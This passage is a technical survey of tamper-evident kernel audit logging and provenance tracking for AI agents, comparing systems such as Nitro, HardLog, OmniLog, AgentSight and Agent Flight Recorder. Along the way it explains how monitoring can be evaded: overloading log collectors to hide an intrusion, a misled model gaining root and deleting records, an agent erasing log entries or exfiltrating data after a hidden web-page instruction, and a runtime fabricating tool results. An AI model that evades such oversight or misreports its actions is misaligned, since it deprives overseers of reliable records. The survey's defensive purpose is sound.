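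After Nitro seals its records, each core passes them to a shared buffer every 200 milliseconds, and a user-space program empties that buffer once a second. Mishra and Sekar say that this makes Nitro's tamper window a thousand times as long as that of their own system, WinSeal. They measure the window until a record leaves the machine, whereas Zhao and colleagues measure it until the record is sealed. Both measurements matter to an investigator because an intruder can't secretly alter the last second of Nitro's records but can still destroy it, and that second may contain the only record of how the intruder got in.

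Separate logs also make it harder to establish the order of events. An auditor needs to know whether an agent's process read the password file before or after it sent data to a server, but the two calls may run on different cores. The auditor has to merge the logs by timestamp, so the order depends on the cores' clocks agreeing, which Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume.

### Speed and lost records

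Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro in virtual machines on a server with an AMD EPYC 9654 processor. Each virtual machine ran Linux 6.5 with 36 logical cores and 300 GB of memory. The researchers repeated every test 30 times and measured overhead as extra processor time.

Seven stress tests produced as many records as possible, for instance by simulating a mail server, archiving a large folder or compiling the Linux kernel. Other tests covered ordinary use, including web browsing, web serving, a database, encryption and file compression. The researchers compared Nitro with QuickLog2, eAudit without sealing, and eAudit-SEC, their own version of eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added. On a separate machine, they compared Nitro with NoDrop, which protects logs with a feature of Intel processors.

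Nitro's reported performance was 10 to 25 times better than that of existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better in ordinary use. QuickLog2's overhead ranged from 16% to 895%. Nitro's overhead was similar to or lower than that of eAudit, which doesn't seal records.

The differences in lost records matter more for an audit. The table shows the share of log data that each system dropped in the stress tests with 16 threads:

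| Workload | QuickLog2 | eAudit-SEC | eAudit (no seal) | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mail server | 93.9% | 35.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Repeated shell commands | 90.0% | 29.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Archiving a folder | 96.4% | 40.2% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Listing files | 98.0% | 48.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Web server | 95.2% | 34.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Repeated reads and writes | 98.0% | 52.1% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
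| Compiling the Linux kernel | 30.9% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Compiling the kernel is the closest of these workloads to a coding agent's work. Nitro lost no records during it, but QuickLog2 lost almost a third, so even perfectly sealing the rest would have been of limited use.

eAudit-SEC uses the same cryptography as Nitro but performs poorly, which shows that the surrounding design matters as much as the algorithm. The researchers varied two parts of that design in the mail-server test. With 16 threads, separate signing on each core accounted for 80% of the variation in running time, and less frequent transfers accounted for most of the rest. The timing of the transfers had the larger effect on lost records.

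If a record is lost after Nitro seals it, the running tag covers a record that the auditor never receives, so an untampered log fails the check. If the record is lost before sealing, the log passes despite the gap. If losses were evenly spread, a 2% loss rate would leave a gap in most stretches of a few hundred records.

Mishra and Sekar criticise Nitro for this and designed WinSeal to tolerate losses. WinSeal gives every record on the machine the next number in a single sequence, and the number determines the key. The cores take turns only to get a number and then compute their tags in parallel. If record 500 is missing, the auditor sees the gap and can still check record 501. The shared sequence also fixes the order of records from different cores.

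WinSeal's overhead with sealing averages 15%, compared with the 6% that Mishra and Sekar give for Nitro. WinSeal also brings back a large store of keys, which a user-space program prepares in batches of 65,536 and places in a 2 MB kernel array with room for two batches. An attacker without root can try to overload the machine so that it drops records. Mishra and Sekar leave administrators to decide whether a missing number indicates an attack. For an agent's audit log, a visible gap that someone has to explain seems better than a whole batch that fails for unknown reasons.

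### Nitro-R: fewer records to seal

A variant called Nitro-R removes repeated records before sealing. It keeps a table of recent events and drops a new record if it has already logged the same system call, from the same process and with the same arguments, within the past second. A process that repeats one call continuously therefore leaves about one record a second.

In the stress tests, Nitro-R's overhead was on average 24% lower than Nitro's, and it removed 88% of the redundant records. In ordinary use, its overhead was on average 11% lower, and it removed 50%. (The paper's introduction gives the overhead reduction as 34%, which is higher than either figure.) Zhao and colleagues also report zero loss for Nitro-R, but their definition of loss ignores the duplicates it discards on purpose. They recommend plain Nitro where log integrity matters most, such as in banks and government. The same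 advice applies to an agent's audit log, because if a program tried to access a forbidden file 500 times in a second, Nitro-R's log would show only one attempt.

Even plain Nitro monitors only 68 system calls, including those that start programs, open and delete files, and connect to servers. The published list contains no call for renaming a file or loading a kernel module. Programs often save a file by writing a new version and renaming it over the old one, so anyone who uses Nitro for a coding agent should add the rename calls.

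### What has to be true before the seal protects anything

Zhao and colleagues assume that an attacker can't read secrets in kernel memory before becoming root. A flaw that leaks kernel memory to ordinary users would break this assumption. Nitro also depends on overwritten values being unrecoverable and on the starting key and state staying secret, since anyone who copies that key and state at installation can forge the entire log.

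The other main assumption is that the kernel finishes sealing before the attacker gains root. This is plausible, since sealing takes less than a microsecond in the older designs and the fastest exploit in Mishra and Sekar's test took 8 milliseconds. It is less certain for the last step of an exploit, because KennyLoggings runs each system call before creating its record. If the last call gives the attacker control of the kernel, its record may never be sealed, though the records of the earlier steps would still be intact.

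Zhao and colleagues also tested detection on two recorded attacks, with 20 runs each. Nitro flagged every altered log and correctly identified the unmodified records. They added this test at reviewers' request. It mainly confirms that the code follows the mathematics, and it doesn't test the assumptions.

If the log already belongs to another account, the seal adds little protection against a misled model or a compromised runtime that never becomes root. It helps when one of them does become root, because the records up to that moment remain protected. Many developers let the agent run commands as root without a password, so a misled model can become root with its first tool call, without an exploit. Only the records from before that call would still be protected.

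## Getting records off the machine without losing them

A seal lets an auditor detect changes to a record, but it can't recover a lost one. Suppose the test runner deletes `results.db` and the kernel puts a sealed record of the deletion in its buffer. A user-space program such as auditd collects the record and writes it to a file. At first the written data is only in memory, and the kernel copies it to disk a little later unless auditd asks it to do so immediately. A forwarding program may then send the record to another machine, which must also store it.

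A record can get lost at every stage. The kernel's buffer may be full. A crash or power cut wipes whatever is still in memory, sometimes including the latest seal. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) points out that, as a result, sealed logs often fail their checks after an ordinary crash, and administrators can't easily tell such a failure from tampering. An intruder with root can stop auditd or delete its log file. If the network fails, records wait in the forwarder's queue, and a restart erases them if the queue is only in memory. The forwarder should therefore keep each record on disk until the receiver confirms that the record is stored.

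Records also disappear in normal operation, because auditd deletes its oldest file to make room for a new one. By default, it keeps five files of 8 MB each. At the 850 bytes per record that Zhao and colleagues measured for auditd, these files hold fewer than 50,000 records. On a machine that logs every system call, one test run with 40,000 calls would cause auditd to delete most of the earlier records.

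### When the buffer is full

If events arrive faster than auditd can collect them, the kernel has to drop records, make programs wait or stop the machine. Logging that drops records and lets programs continue is fail-open. Logging that holds programs back until there is room for their records is fail-closed. Linux audit supports both, through the `auditctl` command for the kernel's buffer and auditd's configuration file for the disk:

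| Choice | Full buffer | Full disk | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the record | `--backlog_wait_time 0`, with `-f 0` (silent) or `-f 1` (warning) | `disk_full_action = SUSPEND` | The machine keeps working, but the log has gaps |
| Slow the program | `--backlog_wait_time` above 0 | No equivalent | Programs stall, including ones unrelated to the agent |
| Halt the machine | `-f 2` | `disk_full_action = HALT` | Anyone who can cause an overload can stop the machine |

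By default, the kernel makes a program wait for up to a minute, then drops the record and prints a warning. It counts the records it drops, but the count doesn't show which ones they were.

With `-f 2`, the kernel deliberately crashes the machine when auditing fails. This prevents further unrecorded actions but loses the records still in the kernel's buffer. The setting may suit a server that must never act without a log, but on a developer's laptop, a heavy build could trigger a crash and destroy unsaved work.

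### Hiding one event behind a million others

An agent can cause an overload without any special rights. A parallel build or a search through a large folder produces many events, and a misled model can start either with an ordinary tool call. Since all processes share the program that collects the records, a burst from one process can crowd out the records of another.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, use the term "super producer" for a process that generates events faster than an audit system can record them. On a 32-core physical machine, it made Sysdig drop 98.9% of events and LTTng, another tracing tool, about 60%. Linux Audit lost nearly all events once the process reached 1% of its top speed. They also tested whether a burst of events from one web application could hide an intrusion into another on the same server. In 120 attempts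 per system, Sysdig and Linux Audit missed the intruder's connection every time, and LTTng missed it 107 times. Giving each application its own control group barely helped, because the groups limited the applications but not the shared collector's workload.

A bigger buffer delays the loss of records but doesn't prevent it. With the largest buffers the test machines could support, Linux Audit still dropped over 99% of events, and Sysdig dropped 86% to 88% on 32 cores. Removing redundant records before storage didn't work either, because the algorithm tested handled about 2,000 events a second on each core, while a super producer easily generated 100,000 a second.

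Collectors that never drop records can instead slow down other applications. Jiang and colleagues built two such versions of Sysdig and ran them while a super producer was active in a separate control group. In the worst case, another application lost 56% of its performance with one version and 84% with the other. An attacker who can't hide their records can still make the machine almost unusable, and an administrator may then switch off the logging.

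NoDrop logs each thread's records using that thread's own processor time. (A thread is a sequence of instructions that a process can run in parallel with others.) The kernel gives every thread a separate buffer. When the buffer is full, the kernel pauses the thread and runs a small logging routine inside the same process. The thread continues when the routine has dealt with the records. A build that creates a million events therefore slows itself down, while the records of other processes stay in their own buffers. Memory protection keys, a feature of Intel processors, prevent the monitored program from changing the logging routine's memory.

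NoDrop lost no events in these tests and missed none of the 120 intrusions. Across eight hardware configurations, it increased the running time of applications by 6.58% on average, less than Sysdig did. The increase was between 14% and 34% for Postmark, a benchmark that handles many small files. A coding agent's work is probably more like Postmark than like file compression or encryption.

NoDrop prevents the loss of records through overload, but it hands them over only when a thread's buffer is full or the thread ends. A quiet thread's records can therefore stay in kernel memory for a long time, and this may happen in an agent runtime that mostly waits for the model. Jiang and colleagues don't seal those records because they assume that nobody can attack the kernel part of their system. An intruder who reaches the kernel could therefore find them unprotected.

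### Saving the record before the action goes ahead

The surest way to keep a record is to store it out of reach before the kernel carries out the action. Ahmad and colleagues measured the delay that keeps ordinary systems from doing this. Sending one 512-byte message to a drive over USB 3.0 took 90 microseconds, while sending 2,000 together took about 2 microseconds each. A test run with 40,000 system calls would take 3.6 seconds longer if it waited for a separate transfer at each call, whereas transfers in large batches would take less than a tenth of a second in total.

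HardLog sends records to an audit device, a small separate computer with its own storage, which accepts new records but won't let the monitored machine change or delete old ones. A program has to wait only when it asks to start another program or change its privileges, because waiting matters most for these requests. HardLog sends the record of the request and all records still in the buffer, and the kernel lets the program continue only after the device confirms their arrival. Programs don't wait for other records, such as those for reading files, which follow within 15 milliseconds. On a range of real programs, the average slowdown was 6.3%.

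If the test runner starts an exploit as a new program, the record of the start is safe before the exploit's first instruction runs. An exploit that runs inside an existing process has up to 15 milliseconds before its latest records leave the machine, about as long as the fastest exploits in Mishra and Sekar's test needed to become root and stop the logger.

HardLog is fail-closed. When the device is almost full, it signals the monitored machine, which blocks every thread that would create a new record until an administrator retrieves and deletes old ones. Ahmad and colleagues expect this to be rare, since enterprise machines typically produce at most a gigabyte of logs a day and a 64 GB device would last for months. But an agent that creates records in bulk could fill it much sooner. The administrator's encrypted connection to the device also runs through the monitored machine, so an intruder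 can cut off access to the log but cannot read or alter it. The prototype was a USB-connected development board. Its code repository, Microsoft's *Hardlog*, has been read-only since August 2025.

*Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes OmniLog, which protects records without a separate computer. OmniLog places a small monitor beneath the operating system, where the processor gives it more privilege than the kernel. On ordinary PC processors the monitor is part of a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and on Arm processors it uses a protected area called TrustZone. For every system call, the kernel creates a record and passes it to the monitor, which copies it into memory that the kernel can't access. The kernel carries out the call only after the record has been copied.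 The monitor later writes the records to a drive of its own. It also intercepts requests to restart or switch off the machine, so an intruder can't wipe the records by rebooting.

Copying within memory is much faster than sending data to a device. On the PC prototype, OmniLog added a little over a microsecond to each system call, or about a twentieth of a second over a run with 40,000 calls. The average slowdown over eight real programs was 3.6% on the PC and 3.2% on the Arm board, even though OmniLog recorded every system call. The database SQLite slowed down much more, from more than 550,000 system calls a second on each core to about 295,000.

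Gandhi and colleagues had good reason to record everything, since protecting the buffer is of little use for calls that the audit rules leave out. They compared the system calls in 164 published kernel exploits with seven common sets of audit rules. The best set covered 15.4% of an exploit's calls on average, and five of the seven sets missed every call in more than 40% of the exploits.

OmniLog is also fail-closed. It blocks system calls if its memory buffers fill up, and if its drive fills up, the computer halts until someone retrieves the log. The prototypes can't retrieve logs yet, so they can't run in production. Because the kernel writes each record before carrying out the call, the record can't show whether the call succeeded.

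Both systems preserve records of what happened before an attacker took control of the kernel. Both also trust the administrator, who can delete records from the device or drive, so a dishonest operator can delete them too.

Slowing or pausing only the agent's own processes seems the best response to an overload. A developer can tolerate an agent that waits a few more seconds much more easily than a machine that crashes or a log with an unexplained gap. NoDrop comes closest to this, though it would need a way to move its records out of kernel memory sooner.

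### Append-only files, forwarding and write-once storage

Most people who run agents today have no audit device or special monitor, but they can set the append-only flag on the log file, forward a copy of each record to another machine, or use write-once storage. The table assumes that the agent runs without root and that the sending machine has no permission to delete anything on the receiving one.

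| Attacker | Append-only file | Forwarding | Write-once storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled model | Can't change old records | Can't change delivered records | Can't change written records |
| Compromised runtime | Can't change old records | Can't change delivered records | Can't change written records |
| Root attacker | Can clear the flag and rewrite the file | Can stop or falsify later records only | Can stop or falsify later records only |
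| Kernel attacker | Can ignore the flag | Can stop or falsify later records only | Can stop or falsify later records only |
| Dishonest operator | Can rewrite the file | Can rewrite the copy, unless someone else controls the receiver | Can swap or withhold the storage |

The append-only flag adds no overhead and, as long as the agent had no root access, would have stopped OpenClaw from removing log entries in response to chat messages, but it offers little protection beyond that.

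Forwarding gives the most protection for the least effort, but it protects only records that have arrived. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested how NovaFabric delivers sealed records of agent runs from 314 machines in ten regions to a central service. The service lost none of them, but it never accepted more than 61.6 requests a second, no matter how many the machines sent, and the slowest 1% of requests took at least 26.8 seconds. Until the service confirms a record, the sender's copy may be the only one, and an intruder on that machine can delete it.

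Ahmad and colleagues note that somebody has to replace write-once drives by hand when they are full. An administrator also has to go through the machine's operating system to read one remotely, and if an attacker controls that system, the administrator can't verify that the data came from the drive.

### Checkpoints that somebody else keeps

The problem in the last row of the table is hard to solve with storage alone, because the operator usually owns the storage. A witness can catch the operator rewriting the log, even if the witness has no copy of it. The witness keeps a checkpoint, which contains the log's length and latest hash or root and takes up less than a hundred bytes. It never receives the records, so it doesn't learn what the agent did.

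Suppose an agent's machine creates 400 records a minute and sends a checkpoint every 60 seconds. At 12:00:00 the log has 9,000 records, and at 12:01:00 it has 9,400. The agent opens a customer list at 12:00:20 (record 9,133), sends data to an unknown server at 12:01:05 (record 9,433) and deletes a folder at 12:01:50 (record 9,733). The operator, who has all the keys, starts trying to hide these actions at 12:01:55.

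| What the operator does | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes record 9,133 and reseals everything after it | Detected, because the first 9,400 records no longer give the root that the witness stored at 12:01:00 |
| Cuts the log back to 9,100 records | Detected, because the witness stored a length of 9,400 |
| Removes records 9,433 and 9,733 and reseals the rest before 12:02:00 | Accepted, because the witness has nothing later than record 9,400 |
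| Makes the same change after the 12:02:00 checkpoint | Detected |

Up to a minute of records can still be lost, and in this example that minute contains the two worst actions. If the 12:02:00 checkpoint arrives 50 seconds late, the operator has 110 seconds instead of 60 to delete records. The witness therefore has to report missing or late checkpoints, even though network faults will cause most of them.

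Changing keys closes part of this gap against a root attacker. If somebody breaks in at 12:01:30 on a machine that seals its records as Nitro does, they can't remove record 9,433 without breaking the seal. But the attacker or the operator can still destroy the records. The witness can then prove that at least 9,400 records existed but can't restore any of them, so the machine's log needs a second copy as well as checkpoints.

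A dishonest operator can also keep two versions of the log. They share the first 9,400 records, but only one goes on to show the upload. The operator gives that version to the insurer and the other to the customer. Each passes every check on its own, because nothing inside a log shows that another version exists. If the insurer and the customer both compare their copies with the same witness's checkpoints, at least one will find a mismatch. The witness should accept a new checkpoint only with a consistency proof from the previous one, so that it never endorses two contradictory histories.

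This works only if the readers use the same witness, or witnesses that compare the checkpoints they receive. Otherwise, an operator might send each witness a different version of the log. With several witnesses, the readers can require a minimum number of signatures on every checkpoint. If there are `n` witnesses and each checkpoint needs `k` signatures, any two checkpoints share at least `2k − n` signers. With seven witnesses and five signatures, that is at least three. Even if two of the seven work for the operator, at least one of those three is honest and won't sign conflicting histories.

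Readers also need to know which log belongs to which agent. Otherwise the operator can register two logs for one agent, each with a consistent series of checkpoints, and show whichever one it prefers.

### Agent Flight Recorder and halo-record

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) uses a public blockchain as the witness. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single party can easily rewrite it. The system intercepts each tool call, chains the records and builds a Merkle tree over every hundred of them. It combines the tree's root with the previous result and publishes the 32-byte value on the blockchain, a step called anchoring. The records themselves stay off the chain, and the recorder can encrypt each one with a separate key. An operator can then let an auditor read three records out of a thousand without revealing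 the others.

Bindschaedler and colleagues favour this method for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party to hold the evidence. For a company's internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. Where both sides have already chosen an auditor, they say a public log or a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper. They didn't test any of these alternatives against their own system.

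The recorder took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action. Plain JSON logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes in the same test, so the recorder adds about 28 microseconds, which is negligible next to a tool call. Most of the test data was synthetic, but replaying 38 actions from real SWE-agent runs gave a similar pattern.

More frequent anchoring leaves less time for tampering but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 anchors on a test network and estimated the price for 100,000 actions, assuming one action per second:

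| Actions per anchor | Time left open | Cost on Ethereum itself | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

By the same calculation, anchoring every minute on the cheaper network would cost about $3.80 for those 100,000 actions, which take a little over a day of continuous work. Price is therefore no reason to anchor less often. Anchoring after a fixed number of actions is a bigger problem, which a timer would solve. An agent that acts once every ten minutes would take almost 17 hours to reach 100 actions, and its latest records would have no outside protection until then.

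The researchers edited, deleted and reordered records at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone detected everything except changes to the last record, and the Merkle tree detected those too. Only the version with anchors could detect a second history, and it did so at all ten positions. The 100% detection rates overstate the protection, because the test assumed that the stored tree was intact. The researchers acknowledge that after a break-in, detecting a shortened log requires a copy on another machine.

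Agent Flight Recorder protects the records it receives but explicitly does not aim to ensure that every action reaches it. A missing group of a hundred records breaks the link between anchors, but an action that never entered its group leaves no trace. An operator can also delay anchoring on purpose, so someone has to watch the blockchain for late entries.

halo-record is a simpler tool for software vendors whose customers ask what an agent did with their data. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes it as a small Python package by Brian Kuan that runs inside the agent. It writes one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval and links the lines in a hash chain. Customers can check the chain without a key, but a vendor can just as easily rebuild it after editing the log.

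Kuan acknowledges in his announcement, *Show HN*, that the chain proves integrity but not completeness, and that catching omissions requires a witness outside the vendor. The package now has a command that saves checkpoints to a witness file and another that compares the log with them. According to halo-record's page, anyone can run a witness, but a vendor's own witness doesn't prove completeness to a customer, who needs one they have reason to trust. The project plans to support itself by offering a hosted witness. A witness paid by the vendors it checks isn't fully independent of them, so a customer who relies on the hosted service has reason to ask who pays for it.

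The page calls the result of the comparison a "completeness verdict", although it doesn't establish completeness in the sense used here. The witness can detect when a line covered by a checkpoint has disappeared, but not when the runtime failed to report a tool call.

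## Connecting kernel events to tool calls and policy decisions

Suppose a customer-service agent calls a tool that refunds an order. The kernel's log shows that process 412 opened a settings file, connected to a payment company's server and sent 900 encrypted bytes. The runtime's log shows a call to the refund tool for order 5512. To find out whether the agent paid the wrong customer, an investigator needs both records and a reason to believe they describe the same action.

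Kernel events alone rarely give that reason, because the tool might produce almost the same events when it only looks up an order. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,047 agent sessions, some with planted attacks. Each session has a transcript, the list of tools available to the agent and a system-call trace with about 3,500 events on average. The median malicious session looked the same as the median harmless one even on the kernel measurements that best separate attacks from ordinary work, and only the more extreme sessions differed. Detectors generally worked best with both the transcript and the trace, because each revealed some attacks that were hard to recognise from the other.

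An outside observer can infer which events belong to which tool call, or the runtime can log the connection in an entry that the kernel seals together with its own records.

### Inferring the connection from outside

*AgentSight* reads the model's traffic without the runtime's cooperation. Programs usually hand their messages to a library such as OpenSSL for encryption. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the library's read and write functions, which lets it copy requests before encryption and replies after decryption. Further eBPF programs record process starts, opened files and network connections, and discard events from processes that don't descend from the agent. A user-space program then connects replies with events by three clues:

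- *Ancestry*: the process descends from the agent.
- *Time*: the event follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- *Arguments*: a file name, web address or command from the reply reappears in a system call.

If the model's reply contains the command `pytest` and a child of the runtime starts `pytest` 40 milliseconds later, all three clues link the process to the call. If a test worker opens a file nine seconds later, that event is outside the time window and the file does not appear in the model's reply, so only the worker's descent from `pytest` links the event to the call.

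A second language model reads the connected trace and reports anything suspicious. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made a coding agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged them as inconsistent with the agent's task. In other tests, AgentSight revealed an agent that kept repeating a failed web search and a team of six agents that delayed one another by locking the same files. AgentSight increased running time by an average of 2.9% across three programming tasks, each run three times.

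The paper claims that the three clues "definitively establish causal relationships", but it doesn't report how many of the connections were correct. A compromised runtime can also avoid leaving these clues, for example by waiting before it acts or by encrypting its traffic with code that AgentSight hasn't hooked.

### Following files as well as processes

AgentSight's process tree ends where a file carries the agent's influence to an unrelated program. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, follow that influence by marking both processes and files inside the kernel. They use four rules:

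1. *Process to process*: a new process inherits its parent's mark and keeps it if it later runs a different program.
2. *Process to file*: when a marked process writes to an ordinary file, the file receives the mark and keeps it after a rename.
3. *File to process*: a process that reads a marked file receives the mark.
4. *Child to parent*: when a marked process ends, its parent receives the mark.

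In their test, a script started by the agent wrote a temporary file and renamed it. Later, a monitoring script with no connection to the agent started the program `cat`, which read the renamed file. Rule 3 marks `cat`, and rule 4 passes the mark to the monitoring script when `cat` ends. Langfuse, which records what instrumented applications report about their own activity, showed the agent's part but not the later read. Cui and colleagues note that Langfuse could have linked the two if every program had passed on a shared identifier, but ordinary scripts don't do this.

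Both versions of Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs on each of two machines. Because the researchers built the scenario around their own rules, this confirms that the code follows the rules but not that the rules make the right connections. Overhead was 0.2% to 3.5% in a synthetic test that repeatedly started processes and read, wrote and renamed files. The lowest figure is indistinguishable from zero because the measurements varied by more than a percentage point.

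The fourth rule can spread marks too far, as the Agent-Warden paper acknowledges. If a developer reads one of the agent's files with `cat` in their own terminal, the mark passes to `cat` and then to the developer's shell, and every command they type there afterwards inherits it. Marks can also disappear when the machine restarts or runs short of memory, and Agent-Warden misses files that programs access through io_uring or map into memory. A mark is only yes or no, so it can link a file to an agent but not to one of the agent's tool calls.

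*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reads decrypted traffic as AgentSight does, but it gives each new independent prompt a numbered label and passes that label through processes, files and network connections. In one test, an agent left behind a job that the system's scheduler later ran outside the agent's process tree. The label on the job's file connected the job to the original conversation. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that its time window and process tree should both miss this connection, but they leave a direct comparison for future work. One label can cover several exchanges with the model, so it doesn't identify a single tool call. AgentLoupe added 4.5% to 8% to the running time of three tasks. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often it misses a connection or makes a false one.

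Neither the AgentSight paper nor the Agent-Warden paper describes a sealed log. Both systems send their events to user-space programs that assemble the history, and AgentLoupe stores its history in an ordinary database. It would be better to seal the raw events in the kernel and let auditors match them to tool calls and policy decisions, since auditors could then redo the matching with a better method. Sealing the inferred connections would preserve any mistakes in them.

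### Entries that a program submits

The runtime already has the details of each tool call, so before it starts a tool, it could send the kernel an entry with the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier for the call. The interface would be write-only, so the runtime could add entries but not change or remove them. The kernel would add the sender's identity, the time and the entry's position in the log, then seal the complete entry.

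Linux already accepts messages like this, though it doesn't seal them. A program with the capability CAP_AUDIT_WRITE can send its own messages to the kernel's audit system, and programs that handle logins do so routinely. When somebody enters the wrong password while trying to become root, the record looks roughly like this:

```
type=USER_AUTH msg=audit(1790848930.159:24270):
  pid=3280 uid=1000 auid=1000 ses=1
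  msg='op=PAM:authentication acct="root" exe="/usr/bin/su" res=failed'
```

The kernel supplies the time, the record number 24270, the process, the user, the login ID and the session. The program chooses the message type and writes everything between the quotation marks. That includes `exe`, the program's path, which a reader could easily mistake for a value the kernel had checked.

Such a record proves that a particular process sent a particular message at a particular point in the log, but not that the message is true. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes the same limit for signed statements about software.

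A submitted entry is still better evidence than a line in the runtime's own file. If the runtime submits "run the test suite" before it runs the command, it can't replace that explanation later. An explanation submitted after the effects is easy to spot because it appears after them in the log. If a hostile test runner submits an entry that imitates the runtime's, the kernel attaches the test runner's process number, which distinguishes the entry from a real one. The process number doesn't help against a compromised runtime, because the runtime's false entries carry the correct identity.

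Linux's existing interface isn't ideal for agents. It requires a capability that an agent running as an ordinary user doesn't have, and granting that capability would also let the runtime submit false login messages. A separate interface that accepts only agent entries would be safer. It would also need to limit each sender's entries so that a flood couldn't push other records out of the buffer.

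Pirch and colleagues list events that an agent should log, including incoming messages, prompt construction, permission checks, skill installation and changes to the agent's memory. The kernel can't recognise most of these on its own, so they can reach a kernel-sealed log only as submitted entries.

### Decisions by policy engines

Many runtimes contain a policy engine, a component that allows or refuses each tool call. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime that should produce an event for every permission decision, and a start and an end event for every call that runs. If the runtime submitted these events to the kernel, they would have the same status as any other submitted entry.

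A "refused" entry shows that the engine reported a refusal, but the action may still have happened by another route, as when Gemini CLI wrote files through the shell. Likewise, an "allowed under policy 12" entry doesn't show that the engine evaluated policy 12. If the engine runs inside the agent's process, a compromised runtime can skip it and submit an approval itself. If the engine runs as a separate process under its own account, the kernel gives its entries an identity that the runtime can't forge. Landlock's records of its own refusals are even stronger evidence.

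The design in *AgentKernel* turns a permission for a tool call into restrictions enforced at kernel hooks. The kernel could then record any attempt to exceed the permission, including attempts by the tool's child processes.

### Governed MCP and AEGIS

No published system for Linux seems to combine agents' own records with sealing inside the kernel. *Governed MCP* does something close to this in Anima OS, an experimental operating system by a single developer. Agents run in a restricted format, WebAssembly, and can reach files, networks and tools only through functions that the kernel provides. Each tool call is therefore a request to the kernel, which receives the tool's name and arguments directly instead of relying on the runtime to report them.

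For each tool call, the kernel checks the request, decides whether to allow it and adds a record to a hash chain. The record contains the time, the agent, the tool, a hash of the arguments, the decision, the check that determined it and the hash of the previous record. Adding a record takes 0.73 microseconds. The latest version of the chain uses a secret key, but the paper doesn't say that the key ever changes. An intruder who reads the key from the kernel's memory could presumably rewrite earlier records.

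The log has other gaps:

- The kernel decides before the tool runs, and the record has no field for the outcome.
- Six system calls that ordinary programs use to store data, fetch data or exchange messages bypass the checks.
- A new chain begins at every restart, so nothing in the next chain shows whether the previous one is missing.
- The text says that the kernel records every decision. In the published algorithm, however, it refuses calls without adding a record when the language model that judges them is unavailable.

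*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a Linux system for research computing clusters. AEGIS uses eBPF to collect an agent's file accesses, network connections and program starts. Once a second, a program on each machine, running in user space rather than the kernel, signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which keeps its decisions in a hash chain. AEGIS detected all four test attacks in all three trials, after about half a second. But someone who became root could alter the evidence before the program signed it, and the researchers assume that an attacker does not begin with root access.

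AEGIS also counts every program start as a tool call. A test run that starts five programs would count as five calls, while a tool that runs inside the runtime's own process would count as none.

### Marking what the kernel observed

A combined log has to keep the kernel's observations apart from the claims of programs. The kernel could mark each field when it creates a record:

| Field | Mark | Source |
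|---|---|---|
| Position and time | Observed | The kernel's counter and clock |
| Process, its start time and its parent | Observed | The kernel's process table |
| Account, login ID and control group | Observed | The kernel's process table |
| Operation, object and result | Observed | The hook that recorded the event |
| Call number | Claimed | The runtime |
| Tool, arguments and purpose | Claimed | The runtime |
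| Policy decision | Claimed | The policy engine |
| Reported outcome | Claimed | The runtime |

The seal should also cover the marks, so that nobody can later present a claim as an observation. The kernel may mark a file name or command line as observed only if it read the text from its own copy, which the program can't change.

Even in a kernel event record, the call number is unverified information from the runtime. When the runtime starts a process for call 17, it passes that number to the kernel, which attaches it to the process and copies it to the process's children. The kernel observes which process started which, but the link between the first process and call 17 comes only from the runtime. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) uses a similar method to monitor machine-learning models. Code inside the application supplies an identifier, and process-creation records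 connect it to the system calls of child processes.

### Checking "run the test suite"

Suppose the model asks the runtime to run the test suite and then to write a summary of the changes. In shortened form, the log might contain these records:

| Position | Process | Observed by the kernel | Claimed by the runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 400 (runtime) | Submits an entry | Call 17: shell tool, `pytest`, "run the test suite" |
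| 502 | 412 | Started by 400, runs the shell | Call 17 |
| 503 | 413 | Started by 412, runs `pytest` | Call 17 |
| 504 | 414 | Started by 413, runs Python | Call 17 |
| 505 | 414 | Opens `tests/test_refund.py` | Call 17 |
| 506 | 414 | Connects to 203.0.113.9, port 443 | Call 17 |
| 507 | 413 | Ends with exit code 0 | Call 17 |
| 508 | 412 | Ends with exit code 0 | Call 17 |
| 509 | 400 (runtime) | Submits an entry | Call 17 finished with exit code 0 |
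| 510 | 400 (runtime) | Submits an entry | Call 18: file tool, write `CHANGES.md` |
| 511 | 400 (runtime) | Submits an entry | Call 18 finished, file written |

An auditor can start with the runtime's claims and look for matching kernel events. Call 17 passes because the kernel recorded the shell, the command and the exit code that the runtime reported. For call 18, the kernel should have recorded the runtime opening `CHANGES.md` for writing, but there is no such record between 510 and 511, so the log doesn't support the claim that the runtime wrote the file. The runtime may have fabricated the result, the tool may have failed without returning an error, or the write may have taken a path that the recorder doesn't cover.

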